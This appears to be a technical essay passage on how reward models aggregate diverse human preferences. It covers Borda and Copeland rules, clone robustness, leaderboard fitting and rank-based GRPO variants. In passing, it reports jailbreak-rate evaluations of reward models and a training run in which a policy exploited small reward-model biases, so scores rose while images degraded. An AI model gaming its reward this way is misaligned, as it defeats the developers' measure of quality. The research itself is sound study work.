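The main test used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both kinds of judgment doesn't receive the standard as an input. In the original data, the model could still infer the standard from the prompt, because the harmlessness judgments mostly came with prompts that asked for something harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the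 same standard as the original annotator, its labels matched the annotator's 63% of the time.

They then took 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, each paired with one safe response and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which a reward model scores the harmful response higher. Accuracy is how often the model agrees with human annotators about which response to an ordinary prompt is more helpful.

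| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

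The cautious score is the first percentile of a response's distribution, so it penalizes responses that score very badly by either standard. With categorical DPL, it cut failures from about 47 of the 187 prompts to 25 but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. DPL also detected that the data mixed two standards. Differences between responses could explain 89% of the variation in utility for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but 53% for the mixture. With categorical DPL, the corresponding figures were 63%, 53% and 41%.

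These results come from reward models only, and nobody trained a chatbot with them. The relabelling also made the standard harder to infer than in the original data. DPL assumes that the two utilities in a comparison are independent draws, although the same person judges both responses by the same standard.

A cautious score also doesn't always help neglected minorities. Compared with leaving out the Pell Grant information, which is worth 0 to everyone, including it is worth −1 to most students and 20 to the rest. The first percentile for including it is then −1, so the cautious score still ranks leaving it out higher. The score protects people from responses that are very bad for them, but can't ensure that they get ones that are very good for them.

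### Majority labels and single labels

The theorem assumes that the training data reflect how many annotators preferred each response. Developers often collect several judgments of a pair and keep only the majority's choice, which turns an 80–20 split and a 51–49 split into the same label. Every $P(y \succ z)$ is then 0 or 1, so ranking by Borda score becomes Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by the share of their pairwise contests that they win by majority.

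*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) recommends this change when several people label each pair, because a Condorcet winner wins all its contests and so comes first. In the five-voter election, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so the reward model ranks A first. Since A now always wins, a finite best fit again requires a small penalty on the scores. But the change doesn't help with unequal stakes. In the Pell Grant example, leaving the information out would now win every comparison, and the fitted gap would grow from 1.39 to a size limited only by the penalty.

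Xiao and colleagues also use this result to explain why RLHF has worked well in practice even though the Borda count can reject a Condorcet winner, which many theorists consider a serious fault. They point out that labelling is expensive, so usually only one person judges each pair. Every recorded preference is then 0 or 1, so standard training already follows Copeland's rule, and a response that beats all the others in the recorded labels gets the highest reward. They call this benefit "largely incidental" because it would disappear if developers collected more labels per pair and trained on all of them.

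The argument is correct about the recorded labels, but those labels are a tiny sample of people's preferences. Suppose one voter from the five-voter election, chosen independently at random for each pair, judges that pair. A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so B comes first 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three rewards are equal. B is therefore more likely than A to be the Condorcet winner in the data, even though A is the Condorcet winner among the voters.

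The expected number of wins is 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, which are the Borda scores divided by five. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts averages over such samples, and the more it averages, the closer its ranking comes to the Borda order. When one person ranks a whole list of responses, as OpenAI's labellers did with four to nine at a time, the Condorcet winner in those labels is that person's favourite.

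### Unanimity and shared parameters

The proof also assumes that training can adjust each response's score separately. Real reward models compute all their scores with the same parameters, which is how they can score responses that nobody has judged. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that sharing parameters can make a reward model contradict a preference that every annotator shares. The Borda count never contradicts such a preference, because the preferred option gets more points on every ballot.

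They study rewards that are linear in two or more known features of a response. Suppose a response's reward is $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, and three responses have these features:

$$a = (2, 1), \qquad b = (1, 1), \qquad c = (0, 0)$$

Sixty percent of annotators give the two features weights of 1 and 3, so they rank $a$ over $b$ over $c$. The other 40% give them weights of −1 and 0, so they rank the responses in the opposite order. The Bradley–Terry fit to these three responses has $\theta_1 = 0.27$ and $\theta_2 = 0$.

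We now add a near-copy of each response. The copies of $a$ and $b$ have less of the first feature, by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The copy of $c$ is $c' = (-\varepsilon, \varepsilon/2)$. The majority prefers $c'$ to $c$ because the gain in the second feature raises their utility by $1.5\varepsilon$ and the loss in the first lowers it by only $\varepsilon$. The minority prefers $c'$ because it has less of a feature they dislike. But because $\varepsilon$ is small, comparing a response with its own copy has little effect on the fit, and the weights stay close to 0.27 and 0. The model therefore scores $c'$ below $c$, by about $0.27\varepsilon$.

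Both groups prefer $c'$ for different reasons, but the fitted weights reflect neither reason. Ge and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs for a wide class of loss functions, including every strictly convex one that takes values below its value at zero. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that the fit can't violate unanimity with only the original three responses, because their features don't lie on a line and a linear reward can produce any gaps between them. However, limiting the size of the weights can break unanimity with just three responses and a single annotator, because the fit then favors comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features.

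Ge and colleagues prove that majority labels don't solve this, since every linear rule that uses only majority preferences sometimes violates unanimity. They also design a rule that respects unanimity by restricting a version of Copeland's rule to rankings that agree with every unanimous preference.

The example uses a linear reward on fixed features, which is a simplification because developers usually train the features too. The error in reward is also tiny, but a small difference in features can matter a great deal to people. Two medical answers that differ only in one digit of a dose may have almost identical features in a reward model, even if every annotator prefers the correct one.

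Richer features would help separate those answers, but a model that gives each response one score still cannot fit every pattern of preferences. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's excess loss into the part due to information its features discard and the part due to conflict among the remaining preferences that no set of scores can fit. In their example, preferences among three responses form a Condorcet cycle, with a two-thirds majority in each pair. The best fit gives all three responses equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, even if the features distinguish all three. Features that cannot distinguish the first response from the third hide the cycle, so in this example better features only move the whole loss from the first part to the second.

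Dong and colleagues conclude that a reward model's features can be too rich. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. With unlimited data and a free choice of scores, however, extra features could not raise the lowest achievable loss, because the model could ignore them. The higher loss they found with more dimensions must therefore come from limited data or imperfect training.

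## How the choice of compared responses changes the learned reward

A standard reward model ranks responses by Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against the comparison pool. The ranking can therefore change when the pool changes, even if every annotator's preferences stay the same. The pool is like the list of candidates in an election, except that some responses can appear in it more often than others and so count more in the average. Even unlimited data doesn't remove this dependence, because it only makes the win rates against that pool exact.

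For two responses $y$ and $y'$ and a pool $D$,

$$B(y) - B(y') = \sum_z D(z)\,\big[P(y \succ z) - P(y' \succ z)\big]$$

Each bracket compares how well the two responses do against the same rival $z$, and is weighted by that rival's share of the pool. If $y$ does better against every rival, no pool can put $y'$ ahead. If each does better against some rivals, either can come out ahead, depending on the pool. When all annotators have the same utilities and follow the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the higher utility does better against every rival, so the pool can't change the order. The pool can change the order when annotators have different utilities or depart from the model.

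### Two types of user and three responses

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of user. Type 1 values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and type 2 values them at 3, 9 and 4. The average utilities are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response is best. Each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, which gives these probabilities:

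| Comparison | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First over second | 0.993 | 0.002 | 0.498 |
| First over third | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.575 |
| Second over third | 0.047 | 0.993 | 0.520 |

Suppose the third response makes up a share $d$ of the pool and the other two divide the rest equally. The formula then gives

$$B(y_1) - B(y_2) = 0.0545\,d - 0.0021\,(1 - d)$$

This is negative at $d = 0.02$ and positive at $d = 0.04$. Raising the third response's share from 2% to 4% therefore moves the first response ahead of the second, although the second has higher average utility throughout.

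The reversal happens because win rates cannot exceed 100%. Type 2 users prefer the second response to the third by 5 units and choose it 99% of the time, so an even stronger preference would barely raise that rate. They prefer the third response to the first by only 1 unit, so the first still wins 27% of the time. Comparisons with the third response therefore capture their mild dislike of the first response but understate how much they like the second. Noisier annotators would reveal more of that preference. If the pool has equal shares of each user type and we halve every gap in utility before applying the logistic function, the second response ranks highest.

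A reversal this close to a tie barely affects a policy, but the error grows with the third response's share of the pool. When all three responses have equal shares, the first response's fitted reward is about 0.07 above the second's. This gap approaches 0.22 as the third response's share approaches 100%. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives the first two responses equally often, the trained policy would give the first about twice as often as the second at equal shares. That ratio would rise toward nine as the third response's share approaches 100%. A policy trained on average utility would instead give the second response about 150 times as often as the first.

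Shirali and colleagues also show that adding a response nobody likes best can reverse the ranking of the other two by a wider margin. The second response leads when only the first two are in the pool. If a third response worth 2 to both types is added with an equal share, the first leads, with a Borda score of 0.62 against 0.55 for the second.

Their next example concerns summaries. Three equally common types of user value short, medium and long summaries as follows.

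| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the highest Borda score, although no type favours it strongly. It wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. Against the short summary, for example, types 1 and 3 each choose it 73% of the time and type 2 only 5% of the time, so two mild preferences slightly outweigh one that is three times as strong. The medium summary would come first whatever each summary's share of the pool, because it does better than the short or the long one against every rival.

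### Disagreement in real surveys

Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center to see whether real disagreements can produce such reversals. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers treated Republicans, Democrats and people who lean towards neither party as three types, and estimated each type's utilities from how often its members gave each answer. For example, if 30% of a group choose one answer and 10% choose another, the model implies that a member would prefer the first to the second 75% of the time.

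When all five answers are equally common in the pool, "not too likely" has the highest Borda score, although each group ranks it second or third. "Not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans, has the highest average utility. Moving a fifth of the pool's probability between answers is enough to change which answer has the highest Borda score.

They then searched 1,519 questions for the smallest change of pool that would alter the ranking. They found one for 306 questions (20%), and for 136 of those it changed the top answer. In half of the cases, moving less than 23% of the probability was enough. These figures describe worst-case pools, and on most questions the Borda ranking agreed with average utility, probably because the groups answered alike. Plans for buying a car are also a rough substitute for preferences between AI responses. Still, the analysis is good evidence that ordinary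 political disagreement can make a ranking depend on the pool.

### When one answer fills the pool

A common response can distort the scores of two rare ones. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes such a case, which we can illustrate with responses $a$, $b$ and $c$. Their utilities are 1, 0 and 5 for 97% of users, and 0, 5 and 0 for the other 3%. Response $a$ has more than six times the average utility of $b$ and wins 71% of their direct comparisons. But $b$ beats $c$ in 3.6% of comparisons, because the minority strongly prefers $b$, while $a$ beats $c$ in only 3.2%. If $c$ makes up 99% of the pool, $b$ gets a higher reward than $a$.

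This would do no harm if the policy could give $c$, the best response. But if the reference model almost never produces $c$, training mostly moves probability from $a$ to $b$. The fitted gap is about 0.05, so the damage is large only when the KL penalty is weak.

A pool in which $c$ has a 99% share is equivalent to a pool of 198 copies of $c$ and one each of $a$ and $b$. Exact copies are easy to merge before training, but near-copies are harder to find, and language models produce many of them. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's probability is often concentrated on a few kinds of answer, so repeated sampling produces the same content with different wording, order or length. The number of versions of each answer then reflects the sampling and filtering more than people's preferences.

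Suppose 100 annotators rank three answers to the prompt "Describe Paris", one each about food, art and romance. Sixty rank them food, art, romance; 12 rank them art, romance, food; and 28 rank them romance, art, food. If every answer has an equal share of the comparison pool, the food answer has a Borda score of 0.567 and the art answer 0.540. If the pool also includes a paraphrase of the romance answer that everyone considers equally good, the art answer moves ahead, 0.585 to 0.575, because it beats each romance answer 72% of the time and the food answer does so only 60% of the time.

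### Weighting responses by how unusual they are

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define the property that this example violates. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\epsilon > 0$ such that adding a response within $\epsilon$ of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than $\delta$ and gives the two near-copies rewards within $\delta$ of each other. The definition assumes that the data reflect the true win rates both before and after the addition. They prove that the standard fit, with a penalty on squared rewards, lacks this property.

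Their remedy gives each response a weight. An embedding first turns each text into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. The weight $w(y)$ is the fraction of the space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. Near-copies divide a region between them, while an unusual response has a large region to itself. The weighted loss is

$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

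Setting its derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero and dividing by $w(y)$ gives

$$\lambda\, r(y) + \sum_z w(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_z w(z)\,P(y \succ z)$$

The right side is a Borda score in which the weights replace the sampled pool. The method therefore still depends on a pool, but one that represents the whole embedding space evenly instead of favoring the responses that a particular model tends to generate.

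We can apply this to the Paris answers using an arrangement of points in a unit square from Procaccia and colleagues. The food answer is at (0, 0), art at (1, 0), romance at (1, 1) and the paraphrase of romance at (0.9, 1). Before the paraphrase is added, the weights are 0.375 for food, 0.25 for art and 0.375 for romance. Afterwards, they are 0.34 for food, 0.24 for art and 0.42 for the two romance answers together.

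| Pool | Food | Art | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers, equal shares | 0.567 | 0.540 | Food |
| With the paraphrase, equal shares | 0.575 | 0.585 | Art |
| Three answers, weighted | 0.563 | 0.545 | Food |
| With the paraphrase, weighted | 0.566 | 0.558 | Food |

The food answer now stays first, but its lead shrinks because the paraphrase is a tenth of a side away from the original and takes some space from the other answers. A closer paraphrase would change the scores less.

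These results depend on the embedding and the distance measure. If a different embedding placed the same paraphrase at the empty corner, (0, 1), all four answers would have a weight of 0.25 and the art answer would come first again. The guarantee also requires people's utilities to change only gradually with distance, which fails for two medical answers that are close together but give different doses. The boundaries of the space matter too, because a garbled answer far from the others could have a large region to itself and therefore a large weight.

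Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, answers about romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but answers about art did after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted loss, the average rewards hardly changed. They built the example to show the problem and do not claim that it is common. Their theory assumes many comparisons of every pair, but in practice each generated response may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses first and treating each group as a single option.

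### Leaderboards for language models

Chatbot Arena, now Arena.ai, is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to all the votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that reward modelling uses the same fit, so the leaderboard effectively ranks the models by Borda score, with the other models as the pool. The voters have different tastes and bring different tasks, so a single set of scores may not fit their votes.

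*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what a leaderboard based on pairwise preferences can hide, using an example with six models and two populations. In the first population, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, users divide equally among ten different rankings. For every pair of models, the share of users who prefer one to the other is the same in both populations, so both produce the leaderboard a, b, c, d, e, f. The top three include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

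How Chatbot Arena pairs models could also affect their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry model assumes unbiased sampling of comparisons, and Gölz and colleagues worry that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. But according to Haghtalab and colleagues, the fit divides each vote's weight by the probability of choosing that pair, so with enough votes every pair counts equally. This weighting doesn't correct for which models enter. A company that enters five similar models still gives their style of answer five places in every other model's pool of opponents.

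The operators' decisions also change the comparison. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), Arena.ai's default ranking has adjusted for answer length and formatting since May 2025, and the site rates models with web search in a separate arena.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether similarity between related models affects their ratings, with 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that were not ties, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. Across all pairs, the log-odds between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted. The figure was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. The figure for versions falls to about 1.2 if ties stay in the data. A likely reason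 for the larger log-odds is that similar answers differ in only a few details, so voters can see more easily which is better.

A company could in principle benefit from this by keeping an old model on the leaderboard for its new one to beat, but the gain would be tiny. With 128 opponents that count equally, an extra 4.4 percentage points against one of them raises a model's average win rate by about 0.03 points. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores for relatedness between models, no model moved by more than 8 points on the leaderboard's Elo scale, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, a correction based on the similarity of answers moved some models by up to 21 points, mostly those whose answers were unlike the other models' answers.

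The order of a large leaderboard is therefore fairly robust to this problem, but the odds it implies between closely related models are not. Reward models may have the same weakness, since developers often compare two responses from one model. In human judgments of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found that log-odds for such pairs were 1.17 times as large as the scores predicted, though the effect did not appear when only the training portion of the data was used. They recommend that a company that wants to know whether its new model beats the old one collect direct votes between the two. In their simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points, while votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points however many were collected.

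## Ranks used directly as training rewards

A reward model turns people's comparisons into scores. Several recent methods convert the scores into ranks before training the policy, or skip the scores and have an AI judge compare responses. These methods modify Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematics problems.

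### GRPO's advantage formula

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses from the policy, often eight, and gives each a reward $r_i$. It then calculates an advantage for each response:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of responses with negative ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage. On a mathematics problem, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the spacing between rewards is not an issue. For a summary or an essay, the rewards come from a reward model or an AI judge, and the gaps between them affect how much each response's probability changes.

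Within a group, GRPO computes each advantage as $ar + b$, where $r$ is the reward and $a$ is positive, so it treats the rewards as an interval scale. But $a$ is 1 divided by the group's standard deviation, so it differs between prompts and gives every group's advantages the same variance. A group of answers that differ only in spelling gets advantages as large as a group in which one answer contains a fatal medical error. With two responses per prompt, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so GRPO uses only the order of the rewards.

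### Four ways to use ranks instead

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, keep the reward model but use only the order of its scores. The response in place $\rho_i$, where 1 is best, gets the advantage

$$A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

so the advantages run from 2 to −2 in equal steps.

*RankBuffer* (2026) replaces the reward instead of the advantage. It stores a short list of earlier responses to each prompt, called anchors, in order of quality. An AI judge places each new response in one of the gaps between anchors, then ranks any responses that land in the same gap. If $q_i$ is the number of responses in the group that rank below response $i$, its reward is $-1 + 2q_i/(G-1)$, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. GRPO's formula then standardizes these rewards. The anchors help sort the responses, but the reward depends only on rank within the group.

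*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) trains image generators by having a model compare every pair of images in a group and using each image's win rate as its reward. If the comparisons contain no ties or cycles, the win rates are equally spaced. They are Borda scores, with the images in the group as the candidates and the model as the only voter.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of comparisons by holding knockout tournaments. In the simplest version, the judge compares responses in pairs. Each winner gets a point and advances, until one response is left. After one or more tournaments with random pairings, the method rescales the points to run from 0 to 1, adds a reward for correct formatting, and standardizes the total.

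These points are not equally spaced. If the judge always picks the better response, the eight places in a group are worth an average of 3, 1.43, 1, 0.69, 0.46, 0.29, 0.14 and 0 points. The step from second place to first covers more than half the range, because only the best response never loses. The tournament structure determines how many points each place is worth. If the judge instead picks two winners from each group of four, the top two responses always tie with 2 points, and the largest step is between them and third place, which is worth an average of 0.86 points.

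### Four responses under each method

Suppose a group has four responses with scores of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.10. The table shows their advantages, assuming a pairwise judge would agree with this order and the knockout points are averages over many draws.

| Score | Standard GRPO | GOPO | Win rate or linear rank reward | Knockout points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.61 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 1.65 |
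| 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| 0.88 | 0.55 | −0.67 | −0.45 | −0.55 |
| 0.10 | −1.73 | −2.00 | −1.34 | −0.99 |

Standard GRPO raises the probability of all three good responses by similar amounts and sharply lowers that of the bad one. The rank-based methods lower the probability of the third response, although it is nearly as good as the best. Knockout points also lower the probability of the second. If the policy gives these four responses equally often, the third wins only 37.5% of comparisons with a random response (counting a tie as half), so rank rewards also lower its probability on average across draws.

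If the scores are accurate, using ranks instead makes updates less effective. Suppose the four responses are equally likely and the policy can adjust each one separately. For small updates of the same overall size, evenly spaced advantages raise the average score 79% as much as standard GRPO's do, and knockout points raise it 59% as much. Even spacing would lose nothing if the scores were 0.90, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.10. A method that uses only ranks can't distinguish between these two groups of scores. If the distribution of scores is known, the best it could do is use the average spacing, as in Laplace's argument about voters.

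### The case against trusting the scores

Supporters of ranks doubt that the scores are accurate. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge has to reduce a long report and several criteria to one number, so a score of 7 may mean different things on different prompts. GRPO already corrects part of this by standardizing scores within each group, which cancels any distortion of the form $ar + b$. Ranks also cancel every other order-preserving distortion, such as a judge's tendency to score good answers too close together near the top of the scale.

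Scores can crowd together more during training. As the policy learns to satisfy the easy criteria, its responses may all score near the maximum on them. If every response in a group gets the same total, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even though a direct comparison might still find a difference between the responses.

Wang and colleagues raise a different problem, which they call illusory advantage. When scores are close together, dividing by their small standard deviation turns tiny gaps into large advantages. For example, scores of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87 become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The policy can then learn to exploit small biases in the reward model. In one of their training runs, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark.

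Ranks don't remove this inflation. Evenly spaced ranks would give exactly the four advantages in that example, and would give the same four to every group of four responses, whether they are nearly identical or vastly different. Wang and colleagues also argue that win rates vary more within a group than scores do, but GRPO divides win rates by their standard deviation too, which cancels the extra variation. Replacing scores with win rates works only if direct comparisons order nearly equal images correctly more often than scores do.

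GOPO doesn't have that possible benefit, because its order comes from the reward model's scores. Choi and colleagues argue that reward models rank responses more reliably than they estimate the gaps between them. That is plausible, but the order is least reliable when the scores are close. GOPO puts the same distance between the first and second responses as between the third and fourth. If the scores in the table are Bradley–Terry rewards, the reward model gives the first response a 50.2% chance of being preferred to the second, and the third a 69% chance of being preferred to the fourth.

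### What the training experiments found

Choi and colleagues trained language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summaries, chat and instruction-following. Each training step used 128 prompts with eight responses each. GPT-5 compared the GOPO models' summaries and chat responses with those of models trained by standard GRPO for the same number of steps. GOPO's win rates were mostly between 50% and 60%. For the largest model, they ranged from 52% to 61% on summaries and from 46% to 59% on chat, depending on the training step and the randomness of sampling. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. At that point, its responses won 50% to 53% of comparisons with those of the fully trained GRPO model.

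Part of this speed may come from larger updates. With eight responses, the mean squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO. Choi and colleagues show that this makes GOPO's gradients larger and moves the policy away from the reference model faster. In the four-response example, GOPO would raise the average score 17% more than GRPO at the same learning rate, even though its spacing is worse. A fairer test would give both methods the same mean squared advantage. The validation reward also averages the reward model's raw scores, whose sizes GOPO discards as unreliable.

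Wang and colleagues trained an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, with eight images per prompt. On their benchmark of 600 prompts, the generator scored 61.30 before training, 63.62 after training with the best absolute-score reward, and 69.46 after training with win rates. But the win rates came from a different reward model, one designed to compare pairs, so the gain could come from a better reward model as well as from using win rates.

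Yang and colleagues kept the judge the same. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, with a 72-billion-parameter model as the judge, and tested it on a benchmark called Deep Research Bench. These are some of the results after one and two passes through the training data:

| Reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, standard GRPO, one criterion at a time | 42.79 | 41.20 |
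| Absolute scores, GDPO (standardizes each criterion separately) | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Knockout in pairs, 3 tournaments | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Groups of four with two winners, 8 tournaments | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The best tournament setting beat the win-rate reward by 4.52 points and the best absolute-score baseline by 4.38. But it was the best of ten settings, each trained once, whose scores ranged from 46.04 to 55.09 and averaged 51.8. The setting that led after the first pass fell behind both baselines after the second. A different AI model also judged the first-pass results for groups of four with two winners, trained with one, two, three or four tournaments. It scored all four settings above every baseline, although the original judge had scored the three-tournament setting below the win-rate reward, at 42.60 against 46.25. The experiment therefore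 supports tournament rewards in general much better than any particular setting.

*RankBuffer* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts. The model averaged 57.27 on four writing and chat benchmarks, against 53.44 for the best method with absolute scores. A reward based on comparing every pair of responses in the group scored 57.71 but needed more than twice as many judge tokens. Leaving out the second stage, which ranks the responses that land between the same anchors, lowered the average to 54.34. The same AI model was the judge in training and on all four benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases.

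These results are good evidence that comparisons can give a better training signal than absolute scores, but they don't show that ranks measure value. Comparisons may help because they order responses more accurately or produce fewer ties, and neither benefit requires the step from second place to first to be worth as much as the step from last to second-last. *RankBuffer* also tested knockout tournaments, which have a large step between second place and first, and ranks based on win rates over all pairs. The tournaments averaged 56.82 and the win-rate ranks 56.38. Because such different spacings gave nearly the same average, these results can't confirm that either spacing is correct.

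Many of the tests are also ordinal. If GPT-5 only picks the better of two summaries, a training method that improves most summaries slightly and makes a few dangerously misleading will have a high win rate.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Adding a response to the group changes the gaps between the other responses' advantages far more under ranks than under standard GRPO. If a fifth response scores 0.895, GOPO's advantages become 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, so the gap between the responses that scored 0.90 and 0.89 grows from 1.33 to 2. Under standard GRPO, the same gap grows only from 0.029 to 0.032. The Borda count violates menu independence in elections in the same way. In training, the policy itself generates the responses being ranked, and many of them are often near-copies.

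GRPO's use of the group mean was supposed to be harmless. If each reward depends only on the response that earns it, the other responses' rewards are independent of it. Subtracting their mean then reduces noise without changing the average update. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that this fails when a response can affect the rewards of others in its group. For a group of $K$ responses, and leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the advantage is

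$$r_k - \bar r = \frac{K-1}{K}\left[r_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne k} r_j\right]$$

Raising a response's reward increases its advantage as much as lowering the average reward of the others by the same amount does. The advantages always sum to zero, so one response's advantage can increase only if the combined advantage of the others decreases.

The damage is clearest with rewards for diversity, which developers use to stop a model from giving the same answer every time. Suppose each response gets a quality score plus a bonus for differing from the others. With two responses, both get the same bonus, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, so two different good answers get the same advantages as two copies of one good answer. The bonus keeps a third of its proper weight with four responses and three sevenths with eight, but never more than half in a group of any size.

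Gao and colleagues propose a correction called Team-GRPO. If $R$ is the total reward of a set of responses, the advantage of response $k$ becomes

$$A_k = R(\text{whole group}) - \frac{K}{K-1}\,R(\text{group without } k)$$

This is $K$ times the change that the response makes to the group's mean reward. With only two responses, Team-GRPO estimates the second term from other data. For rewards built from pairwise comparisons, the correction needs no extra model calls.

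Team-GRPO was tested by training a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions in the same proportions as the people of a given country. The squared error was 0.20 before training. With two responses per question, GRPO made the model collapse onto the most common answer and raised the error to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. With eight responses, the error was 0.18 for GRPO and 0.08 for Team-GRPO. On open-ended prompts with two responses each, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers in ten attempts from 4.3 to 2.7, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.6. However, single answers were better with GRPO, with an average quality of 9.04 compared with 8.51 for Team-GRPO.

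This correction cannot repair rank rewards. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the win rates in a group always average one half, and nothing the policy does can raise the total. Putting win rates into the Team-GRPO formula gives

$$\frac{K}{2} - \frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac{K-1}{2} = 0$$

for every response. With rank rewards, the contest between responses is the entire training signal.

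A contest can still improve the policy, because responses that the judge prefers become more common. But the average reward no longer shows whether the policy is improving, because four dangerous answers earn the same rank rewards as four excellent ones, so Yang and colleagues rely on outside tests. Gao and colleagues show that an update driven by wins and losses is generally not the gradient of any objective, so it need not converge if the judge's preferences form a cycle.

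A developer could avoid making responses compete with each other by comparing each one with a fixed set of references. *RankBuffer* includes a test of this, using seven stored responses per prompt. Training with that reward gave an average score of 51.61 on the four benchmarks, compared with 57.71 when the reward came from comparing all pairs within the group. A likely reason is that the improving policy began to beat most of the references, which left few differences to learn from. *RankBuffer*'s own method updates its anchors during training, and by the end most of the best anchors were the policy's own responses. But the anchors don't enter the reward, so eight responses that all beat every anchor earn the same rewards as eight that all lose to every anchor.

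### When a worse option changes the judge's mind

So far, the points have changed while the judge's view of any two responses has stayed fixed. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that this view can change too. They asked AI judges to pick the best of three images for a prompt, then added a fourth that the same judge considered worse than the top contenders. In one case, the judge picked image A from the first three, but switched to B when the fourth was added. The added image had been made for another prompt, and the judge had rated it 1.1 out of 10 on its own.

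Chang and colleagues tested whether a judge's choice of winner from a set of images depends on which worse image is also present. For each set, they added fifty different worse images one at a time. They then did the same with fifty nearly identical copies of one worse image, as a baseline for the judge's randomness. Across five judges, the winner changed in 22 to 31 percentage points more sets with the different images than with the copies. The effect also appeared in GRPO groups of eight, where swapping one image that lost to all the others changed the judge's favourite among the remaining seven in 17.6 percentage points more groups than the copies did. Reordering the same eight images changed the favourite in 62.5% of groups.

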